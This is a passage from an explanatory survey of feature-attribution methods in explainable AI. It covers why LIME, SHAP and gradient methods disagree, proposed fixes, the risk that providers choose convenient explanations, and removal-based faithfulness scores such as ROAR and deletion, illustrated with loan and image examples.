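The premise that uses differ is well supported. The typing error and the risk factor call for opposite attributions for age, and Bilodeau and colleagues reached a similar recommendation from a theorem that doesn't involve suppressors. Haufe and colleagues' own criterion fits the conclusion less well. A developer who dropped every feature unrelated to the target would delete $X_2$ from Example B and make the model's predictions much worse. An applicant who only wants the bank's score to change can also benefit from a suppressor, as Haufe and colleagues accept. The statistical association property is a sensible requirement for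 claims about the target, but not for every use of an attribution.

This illustrates the main objection to formal criteria, that a precise criterion can still be wrong about what somebody needs. Haufe and colleagues concede that a formalization is hard to validate formally. They propose studying users' needs and having teams from several disciplines and professions agree on the formalization. However, such agreement is weak evidence that the finished explanation will help anyone. Haufe and colleagues are also wary of relying on human judgement alone to validate explanations.

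*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) formalizes the decision instead of the explanation. It values an explanation by the improvement it makes possible on a specified task, and separates three quantities: the best performance any agent could achieve with the explanation, the part of this potential that people's existing decisions do not already capture, and the actual effect of showing people the explanation.

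The debt example shows why the separation matters. Suppose models A and B are equally likely, and the applicant has to decide whether to pay off $5,000. Without an explanation, the applicant will be right half the time. Integrated Gradients doesn't improve on that, because its attribution is 1 for both models. The plain gradient has large potential, because its slope is 1 for one model and −1 for the other, which is enough for the applicant to decide correctly every time. But an applicant who overlooks the sign, and reads either slope as meaning that debt hurts the application, will pay in both cases and still be right only half the time, so the actual effect is zero. Mathematical analysis can find the potential, but measuring the actual effect requires an experiment with applicants.

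Decision value also has limits as a standard. It requires a task with a known payoff, and someone who wants to understand a refusal may not have such a task in mind. It can also be high for things that are not explanations. A warning light that came on whenever the model was probably wrong would improve a loan officer's decisions without giving any reasons for them. That might satisfy the bank, but a refused applicant who asked why would still need a true statement about the model.

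## Whether agreement between methods is evidence, and ways to reduce disagreement

Most lenders have neither a formal criterion for a correct explanation nor an experiment with applicants to fall back on. They can, however, run several methods. If LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients all name bankruptcy as the main reason for a refusal, it seems safe to conclude that it was. This inference has three premises:

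1. The methods all estimate the same quantity.
2. Each method is right more often than chance.
3. The methods' errors are at least partly independent.

If all three conditions hold, agreement is strong evidence. Suppose that each of three methods gets the sign of a feature's effect right 70 percent of the time, and that both signs are equally likely beforehand. If the errors are independent and the methods agree, the probability that they are right is $0.7^3/(0.7^3+0.3^3)$, or about 93 percent. If the methods always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 70 percent, no matter how many methods the lender adds.

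### Shared errors and different questions

Many methods share assumptions, so their errors are not independent. In the previous section's suppressor example, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and the marginal Shapley value gave identical attributions, and all three gave the larger score to the feature unrelated to the target. The three formulas are equivalent on a linear model with a baseline of zero, so using all three provides no more evidence than using one.

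LIME and KernelSHAP also share the weakness of querying the model with altered inputs that often look nothing like real cases. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this. A developer trains a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly on inputs that look artificial. Both methods then make the model look harmless, and an auditor who uses one to check the other will be falsely reassured.

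Methods that estimate different quantities violate the first premise, but their agreement can still be useful. If a feature's pure and full effects are equal, its interactions are absent or cancel out, and the lender does not have to decide how to divide them. Such agreement shows that a conclusion does not depend on which definition is used. Disagreement between these methods is weak evidence that either is wrong, because they estimate different quantities.

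### Agreement as a test of methods

Some researchers have used agreement to judge explanation methods. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each word, are poor explanations, partly because they correlate weakly with other methods. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that their changes had made attention a more faithful explanation. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) examined this practice by measuring how closely established methods agree with each other.

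The researchers trained a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five text datasets. Two of the datasets required judging whether a film review was positive. The other three required comparing two sentences, for example to decide whether one contradicts the other. The researchers took 500 test examples from each dataset and ranked all the words by importance with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the words. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, to approximate Shapley values.

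The mean Kendall correlation between methods was 0.27, so two methods put about 63 percent of word pairs in the same order, against 50 percent by chance. The mean was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. The correlation with attention was 0.17 across both networks. These averages exclude comparisons between a method and its SHAP version, because similar algorithms inflate agreement. For example, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a correlation of 0.97 on one dataset.

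Agreement between two methods on one model was also a poor predictor of their agreement on another. On one of the film review datasets, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

Neely and colleagues argue that grading methods by agreement assumes there is a single ideal ranking, and that a method is worse the less it correlates with that ranking. But a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, and several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no answer to which of them matters more. Accepting agreement as a test would mean concluding that at most one of the methods came close to the ideal on DistilBERT, but the researchers reject the test.

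The correlations alone cannot justify that choice, because they would also be low if most of the methods explained DistilBERT badly. The rankings also cover every word, including many that hardly matter and whose order may be close to arbitrary. The case against the test therefore depends mainly on the sound theoretical argument that a method can be right and still correlate poorly with one that is wrong or measures something else. Neely and colleagues recommend testing specific properties and would use rank correlation as a score only when the correct ranking is known. They still find it useful for checking whether methods are interchangeable. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP had a mean correlation of only 0.28, even though both approximate Shapley values.

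### Averaging explanations

Pratama and Tseng had hoped that averaging would cancel out each method's quirks. Rieger and Hansen tested the idea on images in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019). They ran several methods on the same image, rescaled each heatmap so that its pixels summed to one, and averaged the heatmaps pixel by pixel. In a second version, they also divided each method's score for a pixel by a measure of how much the methods differed there, so that pixels with more disagreement counted for less.

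Their argument for averaging assumes that a true explanation $\phi^*$ exists. If $\phi^{(j)}$ is the explanation from method $j$, $J$ is the number of methods and $\bar\phi$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\phi^{(j)} - \phi^*\|^2 = \|\bar\phi - \phi^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi\|^2$$

The left side is the methods' typical error, and the last term is their spread. Because the spread cannot be negative, the error of the average explanation is never larger than the typical error.

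The formula also shows that averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share. Suppose a feature's true share of the importance is 0.2 and three methods give it 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their average is exactly right. If they give it 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 instead, the spread is the same, but the average is 0.6 and its squared error is 0.16. That is only 4 percent lower than the mean squared error of the three methods, and the method that gave 0.5 was more accurate than the average. Someone who sees only the three scores can't tell which case applies, because a shared error doesn't change the spread.

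Rieger and Hansen tested the averages on five image networks by removing the regions ranked most important and measuring how fast the output fell. The plain average equalled the best single method on one network and beat it by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the other four, where scores were typically between 70 and 85. The average tied with guided backpropagation, which was one of the five methods averaged and produces heatmaps that depend too little on what the network has learned.

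Equal weights are not the only option. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for each prediction:

1. Pick a quality score, such as how little the explanation changes when someone adds slight noise to the input, or how well it predicts the change in output when parts of the input change.
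2. Estimate the score from a sample of such changes.
3. Find the weights, none negative and all summing to one, that give the combined explanation the best score.

With enough samples, the weighted combination should score at least about as well as the best single method, because the procedure could always give that method all the weight. On the image network VGG16, the average change under noise (lower is better) was 0.42 for the combination weighted for this score, 0.52 for the best single method and 0.60 for the plain average. When Decker and colleagues instead chose the weights for predicting changes in output, the figure was 0.64. Improving one score can therefore make another worse. Neither score necessarily reflects what the user wants to know; for example, a heatmap that highlighted the same pixels for every image would be perfectly stable under noise.

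The most serious problem is that an average may have no clear meaning, as when it combines a slope with a contribution. It does have a clear meaning if the explanations differ only in their baseline. In the four-feature example from the section on causes, Integrated Gradients gave (1.5, 1.5, 1, 4) from one baseline and (0, 6, 2, 4) from another. The average, (0.75, 3.75, 1.5, 4), compares the input with an even mix of the two baselines, and its values still sum to the difference in output.

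Averaging can also hide opposite signs, the conflict that matters most to a lender. If one method gives bankruptcy +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the average is zero, and a feature that both methods scored as important disappears from the explanation. Rieger and Hansen kept only positive attributions in their main image experiments, and Decker and colleagues rescaled scores to between 0 and 1, so neither result shows how well averaging handles conflicting signs.

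### Training the model so that methods agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) change the model instead of the explanations. At each training step, the program computes the usual prediction error and explains the model's predictions with both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. It adds to this error a penalty that grows as the correlation between the two explanations falls, then adjusts the network to reduce the total. A setting between 0 and 1 determines the penalty's weight. The penalty combines the correlation of the raw scores with the correlation of their ranks, because two explanations can match closely on one and poorly on the other.

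The researchers tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On the California Housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56 to 79 percent for SmoothGrad and LIME.

The cost in accuracy varied. These figures, in percent, are for a penalty with a weight of one half:

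| Dataset | Ordinary network | Consensus training | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| California Housing | 84.9 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| Electricity | 81.3 | 80.1 | 73.3 |

Consensus training barely reduced the network's performance on Bank Marketing, but on California Housing it eliminated about half of the network's advantage over a linear model, which would have needed no separate explanation.

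The networks did become more nearly linear, but this cannot fully explain the better agreement, because another technique, weight decay, made networks similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement. Linearity does not guarantee agreement, since the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even for a linear model.

Methods might also agree because their explanations have become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature appeared among an explanation's top five. Training for agreement mostly lowered this rate or changed it little. The rate fell from 43.1 to 0.1 percent for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, but it rose from 8.7 to 20.4 percent for SHAP on California Housing. The paper's conclusion that training for agreement does not corrupt explanations is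 therefore a little too strong.

Consensus training produces a different model, so it does not help a bank explain a refusal by the model it already uses. It also weakens agreement as evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that consensus can act as a sanity check, but a check is less informative once a developer has trained the model to pass it. The better argument for the technique is that a lender choosing between two equally accurate models has reason to prefer the one whose explanations depend less on which software produces them. The researchers did not test whether people make better judgements with such models.

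### Splitting the data into regions

The theorems of Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement to interactions and to dependence between features. Their method, GRANITE, looks for groups of cases in which both are weak. It works like a decision tree:

1. Compute two kinds of explanation for a sample of cases and add up the differences.
2. Try splitting the cases by each feature, such as working days and days off. Recompute the explanations within each group, using only cases from that group for masking.
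3. Keep the split that reduces the total difference most, and repeat within each group up to a set depth.
4. Undo splits that achieve too little.

The four-feature model $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$ shows what happens to an explanation. The table gives attributions for the same point as before, (1, 1, 1, 2):

| Cases used for comparison | Explanation | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
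| All | Pure effect, marginal masking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All | Full effect, marginal masking | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All | Full effect, conditional masking | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 2 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | Pure or full effect, marginal masking | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| $X_2 = 1$ and $X_3 = 1$ | Pure, partial or full effect, either masking | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Where $X_2$ is always 1, the product $3X_1X_2$ equals $3X_1$, so the explanations have no interaction to divide. Where $X_3$ is also always 1, it no longer gives any information about $X_4$, and all six explanations agree.

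On hourly data from a bicycle rental scheme, three levels of splitting left between 2 and 16 percent of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the explanations compared. Some of the splits also revealed patterns in the data. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and a single chart of the effect of the hour would blur the two patterns.

The explanations agree partly because they now make a different comparison. The model uses both $X_2$ and $X_3$, but their attributions in the last row of the table are zero because every case in the region has the same values for them. If GRANITE split loan applicants by sex, sex would get an attribution of zero in both groups even if the model treated men and women very differently. An auditor would have to compare the groups to see the difference in treatment.

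Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to interpret. For instance, if the model multiplies two continuous features, each split reduces the interaction without removing it. GRANITE also addresses only differences in masking and in the treatment of interactions, so it would not reconcile the plain gradient with Gradient×Input.

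### Investigating and reporting disagreement

Instead of trying to remove a disagreement, an analyst can find out where it comes from. Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure in four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same features.
2. Compare their masking rules and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
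4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not account for the difference.

For the bankruptcy with opposite signs, the first step might be enough. If one program explained the score for refusal and the other the score for approval, their signs should be opposite. If both explained the same score, the second step would show whether they used different baselines.

Sarpong and Commey also list ten things any study using attributions should report: the model and the output explained, the features, the baseline, the masking rule, the path or sampling design, the axioms the method satisfies, the number of samples and random seeds, the result of a sanity check such as randomising the model's weights, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known ways the method fails.

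The procedure is useful mainly for exposing differences in setup that look like conflicts about the model. It does not determine which setup suits the lender's question. Sarpong and Commey treat a disagreement as informative only if the methods also share a path and a way of perturbing the input. Two methods that match in all these respects compute almost the same thing, so any remaining difference may well come from how they divide interactions or from a software fault.

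Claims about the stability of explanations have a similar gap if they do not name the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show this with three networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared heatmaps from before and after the final phase of training, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The score is the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once. They made the heatmaps with two related gradient methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++:

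| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable when measured with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stability should either name the method, just as a claim of statistical significance should name the test, or rest on several methods. The study covers two methods and three networks, but one reversal is enough to show that the ranking can depend on the method.

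The advice to prefer networks like DenseNet201 has less support. DenseNet201's two scores are nearly equal, but each compares a method with itself at two points in training, so LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ could highlight different parts of the lung and still produce those scores. Stability is also not always desirable. If training changes what a network relies on, a faithful heatmap should change too.

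Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) designed *XALIGN*, an interface that shows users where explanations disagree so that they know where to investigate. It displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME attributions for a random forest side by side, along with the number of the forest's decision rules that involve each range of values. In the German Credit data, all three attribution methods agreed about the feature "other installment plans", but the rules indicated the opposite. A user who compared only the attribution methods would have seen no reason for caution.

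Kathirgamanathan and colleagues say that agreement between methods does not show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid, but they treat it as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique. That is reasonable for LIME and TreeSHAP, which work quite differently, but less so for TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, which both estimate Shapley values. Disagreement between these two is more informative. For age, TreeSHAP gave negative attributions in several ranges where KernelSHAP was close to zero. Someone following Sarpong and Commey's procedure would check for a difference in masking or too few samples before attributing this to the model. The rule counts also need careful interpretation, because they include each rule equally whether it affects many applicants or almost none.

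Three experts tried the interface, and all agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. Showing people that explanations disagree can thus make them more cautious without helping them understand why.

### Choosing the explanation that suits the provider

A bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge over an accurate one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways for a provider to get the explanation it wants without changing the model or the data. It can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random samples until a convenient result appears. Suppose that LIME puts an applicant's sex among the top three features in 80 percent of runs. With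 ten independent runs, the bank would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one explanation that leaves sex out of the top three.

Their main example uses counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would have reversed a decision. They ran ten algorithms for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and nine produced an explanation. One algorithm changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only the bank account, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank could therefore include or omit any feature by choosing the right algorithm. Some programs make this easier by letting the provider list the features that an explanation may mention, so if the provider leaves sex off the list, no explanation will reveal discrimination by sex.

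A provider could have motives other than hiding discrimination for choosing one explanation over another. It could give unwanted applicants advice that is hard to follow, such as doubling their income, and suggest small, easy changes to others. A recruitment site could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. These explanations may be technically correct, so checking them against the model would not reveal that the provider selected them for its own purposes.

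Having several explanations to choose from is harmless, and often useful, when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers look for bugs in their own company's model. For cases where interests conflict, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require providers to disclose which explanation method and settings they used. They also call for independent audits, agreed standards for which method to use in which situation, and more use of models simple enough to read directly.

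Disclosure alone would still let a provider try twenty settings and report the one it liked. Requiring the provider to commit to a method before seeing the explanations works better. Elangovan and Ting propose something close to this for medical devices. Manufacturers would name their attribution method when they apply for approval, and any later change would need a new validation. This would prevent a hospital or manufacturer from switching methods case by case, but it wouldn't prevent the attack on LIME and KernelSHAP, because there the deception is in the model and the provider can run the method exactly as required.

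## Machine-centric evaluation: scoring explanations by the model's own behaviour

Researchers usually choose between attribution methods by removing the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and measuring how much the model's output changes. In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) called this a machine-centric strategy and proposed it as an alternative to judging explanations by eye.

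### The argument for scoring by removal

Their argument, set out step by step, is:

1. An explanation of a network's decision should identify the parts of the input that the network used.
2. If the network used a part, removing it will change the decision or sharply reduce the network's confidence.
3. People cannot see which parts a network used, because a network need not decide as people do.
4. Researchers should therefore score an explanation by what happens when they remove the parts it marks, and not by how it looks to people.

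The third premise is aimed at some researchers' practice of recording where people look in a photograph and scoring a heatmap by how closely it resembles the human pattern. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, this procedure penalises the explanation that highlights the snow. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, add that someone who sees a strange heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

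This is a good argument against judging explanations by how they look, but a weaker one against forward simulation, which compares people's predictions with what the model does.

To put the strategy into practice, Lin and colleagues defined the Impact Score. Let $y_i$ be the network's decision on image $i$ and $z_i$ its confidence in that decision, and let $y'_i$ and $z'_i$ be the same quantities after removing the marked region. The score is the share of images for which the decision changes or the confidence falls by at least half:

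$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y'_i \neq y_i \ \text{ or } \ z'_i \le 0.5\,z_i\,\big]$$

A strict version counts only changed decisions. Here are four invented images:

| Image | Decision before and after | Confidence in the original class | Counts | Counts in the strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog, then wolf | 0.90, then 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Car, then car | 0.80, then 0.35 | Yes | No |
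| 3 | Cat, then fox | 0.60, then 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Boat, then boat | 0.95, then 0.70 | No | No |

The Impact Score is 75 percent and the strict score is 50 percent.

### The test on 410 photographs

Lin and colleagues applied both scores to ResNet-50, an image network, using 410 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They compared LIME, SHAP and two newer methods, Expected Gradients (which approximates Shapley values and borrows from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) and GSInquire:

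| Score | LIME | SHAP | Expected Gradients | GSInquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Score | 38.0% | 44.1% | 51.2% | 76.1% |
| Strict score | 35.1% | 40.2% | 47.8% | 50.7% |

GSInquire leads Expected Gradients by 25 points on the first score and 3 points on the strict one. Removing GSInquire's regions changed the decision for 208 photographs, against 196 for Expected Gradients, and a gap that small could be chance. Most of GSInquire's lead on the first score comes from photographs in which the decision stayed the same but the confidence fell by at least half. GSInquire had 104 of these and Expected Gradients had 14. The size of the lead therefore depends on counting losses of confidence, and perhaps on setting the threshold at one half.

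The comparison has two other weaknesses. The paper does not report how large each method's regions were or what replaced them. Any method could score highly by marking most of the picture, so the ranking is hard to interpret without the sizes. Also, two of GSInquire's designers, Alexander Wong and Mohammad Javad Shafiee, co-wrote the paper that scored it. The result may still be right, but this overlap is a reason to want an independent replication.

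A further experiment used adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to make a network see a particular wrong object. Lin and colleagues pasted patches of five sizes onto the photographs and kept the cases in which the network switched to the intended wrong class. In those cases they knew, more or less, what had caused the decision. They measured how well each explanation found the patch with Impact Coverage, the area shared by the patch and the marked region divided by the area that the two cover together:

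$$I_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i \cap c_i|}{|a_i \cup c_i|}$$

where $a_i$ is the patch and $c_i$ the marked region. GSInquire scored between 14 and 20 percent, depending on the size of the patch. SHAP and Expected Gradients stayed under 4 percent and LIME under 2.

Even the best method scored only about 20 percent on Impact Coverage, but this score doesn't separate errors of size from errors of position. A region the same size as the patch scores 20 percent if it covers a third of the patch. A region a fifth of the patch's size gets the same score if it lies entirely inside the patch, even though it is in the right place.

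The published results for the patches also contain an apparent mistake. The Impact Score can never be lower than the strict score, because every changed decision counts towards both. Yet the printed Impact Score is lower in 19 of the 20 combinations of method and patch size, and equal in the other. The two columns were probably swapped, since switching them back would remove the contradiction.

### Scores that use the order of features

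The Impact Score removes the whole marked region at once, so it ignores how the explanation ranks features within that region. Deletion and insertion use this ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) calls them the most popular faithfulness scores for images. Deletion masks the features one after another, starting with the most important, and records the model's output each time. The score is the average height of the resulting curve. Lower is better, because removing important features should make the output fall early. Insertion starts from a fully masked input and restores the features in the same order, so higher is better.

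In the invented loan model from the first section, masking bankruptcy and then debt lowers the refusal score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then 0.2, a mean of 0.47. Masking debt first lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 and then 0.2, a mean of 0.53. For insertion, the mean is 0.53 when bankruptcy is restored first and 0.47 when debt is. A lower mean is better for deletion and a higher mean is better for insertion, so the explanation that ranks bankruptcy first does better on both scores.

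Researchers who work on text often score a short list of features, $R$, instead of a ranking. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the list, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else:

$$\text{comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } R}), \qquad \text{suff}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\text{only } R})$$

High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency. Infidelity uses the attributions themselves. It subtracts a random change $\delta$ from the input and asks how well the attributions predict the effect:

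$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}\delta - [f(x) - f(x-\delta)]\big)^2\Big]$$

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

An invented case shows how. A lender's score is 0.6 if the applicant has a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment (having both adds nothing), plus 0.3 if debt is high. An applicant has all three and scores 0.9. One explanation names only the bankruptcy and another names only the debt:

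| Feature named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness prefers the debt and sufficiency prefers the bankruptcy. Neither has made an error about the model.

Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders depending on the choice of $\delta$. The Shapley values here are 0.3 for each feature, while removing one feature at a time gives attributions of 0 for the bankruptcy, 0 for the judgment and 0.3 for the debt. If $\delta$ removes a single feature chosen at random, the one-at-a-time attributions have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06. If $\delta$ always removes the bankruptcy and the judgment together, the output falls by 0.6, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the one-at-a-time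 attributions have an infidelity of 0.36.

### Duplicated evidence and suppressors

The lender's model also contradicts the second premise of the machine-centric argument. It uses the bankruptcy, but removing the bankruptcy changes nothing while the judgment remains. Single-feature removal fails in the same way when used to explain a model. Photographs and texts contain many such duplicates. A dog has two ears, and a hostile review may call a film dull in three sentences. A removal score can therefore give an accurate explanation no credit until the last duplicate is gone.

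Suppressor variables cause the opposite problem. In Example B, from the section on correctness, setting $X_2$ to 0 moves the output from 1 to −4, so naming $X_2$ raises an explanation's removal score even though $X_2$ has no relation to the target. Haufe and colleagues conclude that explanation methods and the scores used to assess them have the same limitations. Many of the methods are built on removal, so a removal score cannot expose the limitations they share.

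This misleads only readers who take the score as evidence about the target, since the model does respond to the input $X_2$. Duplicated evidence is a more general problem because it also affects claims about the model's function.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

A third problem with the second premise is that a photograph with a grey rectangle in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may make errors because of the rectangle itself and not because information is missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached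 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Explain the network's prediction for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most important pixels in each image, say the top 30 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
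4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. A lower accuracy means a better explanation.
5. Repeat with other percentages and several training runs.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

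On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients did much better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages their squares, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the score comes from a different network than the one somebody wanted to explain. ROAR measures how much information about the target the removed pixels contained. Duplicates remain a problem because accuracy may stay high until every copy of the evidence is gone, so Hooker and colleagues measure it at several percentages of pixels removed. Suppressors also still count as important. If $X_2$ is removed from Example B, a model retrained on $X_1$ alone can explain at most about 4 percent of the target's variance, given the variances of 1 and 25 used earlier.

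Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that ROAR scores can fail to reflect the model's behaviour. Suppose the target equals the first of two independent coin tosses. An explanation that always names the first toss, whatever the model does, gets the best possible ROAR score. If a badly trained model relies on the second toss, an accurate explanation of that model gets the worst possible score.

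They also found that ROAR has a flaw that affects real images. Accuracy after retraining was 71 percent when they erased half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, but 28 percent when they erased half as a single random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation. ROAR therefore favours methods that produce compact heatmaps over those that produce scattered dots.

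Song and colleagues found that blurring a heatmap, which makes it more compact, improved the ROAR score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of blur. They correctly point out that blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the heatmap. But this does not prove that the better scores are undeserved, since smoothing a noisy measurement often brings it closer to the truth without adding information. The random rectangle is more convincing evidence of undeserved scores, because it contains no information about the model.

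Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified a related fault. The shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise. Their method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours to make the outline harder to see. It needs no retraining, saves up to 99 percent of the computation and gives more consistent rankings. However, blurring improved ROAD scores as often as ROAR scores, in 76 or 78 of 81 comparisons.

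### The choice of filler can decide the winner

Evaluations that keep the original network still have to replace the missing pixels with something. Picard and colleagues tried 11 masking rules, including black, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, on more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet50 network. The attribution methods' ranking by deletion score changed a great deal from one rule to another.

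Han and colleagues found in their life expectancy experiment that setting features to zero favours one group of methods and adding noise favours another. Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even for linear models. With zeros, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and single-feature removal get the best possible deletion score, and with noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. The capital forecast from the first section, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, shows why. If somebody has $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, setting the first to zero lowers the forecast by $105,000 and setting the second to zero lowers it by $10,000, so the first should rank higher. But adding a small amount to the second changes the forecast nearly ten times as much as adding the same amount to the first, so under noise the second should rank higher.

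Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues think this is misleading. Insertion starts from a fully masked picture, and about 80 percent of its score came from pictures that the network represents very differently from its training images. A method can score well by quickly restoring the parts that make the picture more familiar to the network. Most of the deletion score came from pictures closer to ordinary images.

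Realistic fillers can put back the information they are meant to remove. If a network recognises a husky by the snow, and an image-generating program replaces the snow with something that fits the scene, it will paint more snow and the score will show no effect. Picard and colleagues instead construct, for each network, an image that produces zero activity in the layer before its final output, and use pieces of it as filler. For a given amount of strangeness, this removed information more effectively than the 11 ordinary rules. We can't tell whether it also ranks explanation methods more accurately without some other way of knowing which method is right.

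### Tests with random weights and known answers

One way to avoid using filler is to change the network instead of the input. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They explain a prediction, replace the network's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and explain it again. If the two heatmaps look alike, the method cannot be showing what the network has learned. For a linear model, the plain gradient passes automatically because its attributions are the weights. A companion test compares the network with one trained on randomly assigned labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the original study fully passed both tests.

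*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images, so failing is weaker evidence against a method than it once seemed. A picture with a single object on a plain background may contain little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights. The researchers made pictures that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation, which earlier work had criticised for depending too little on the weights, highlighted the right object for each network and passed. Passing isn't strong evidence that a method is correct either, because a method that reversed every correct attribution would respond to the weights just as much as the correct one.

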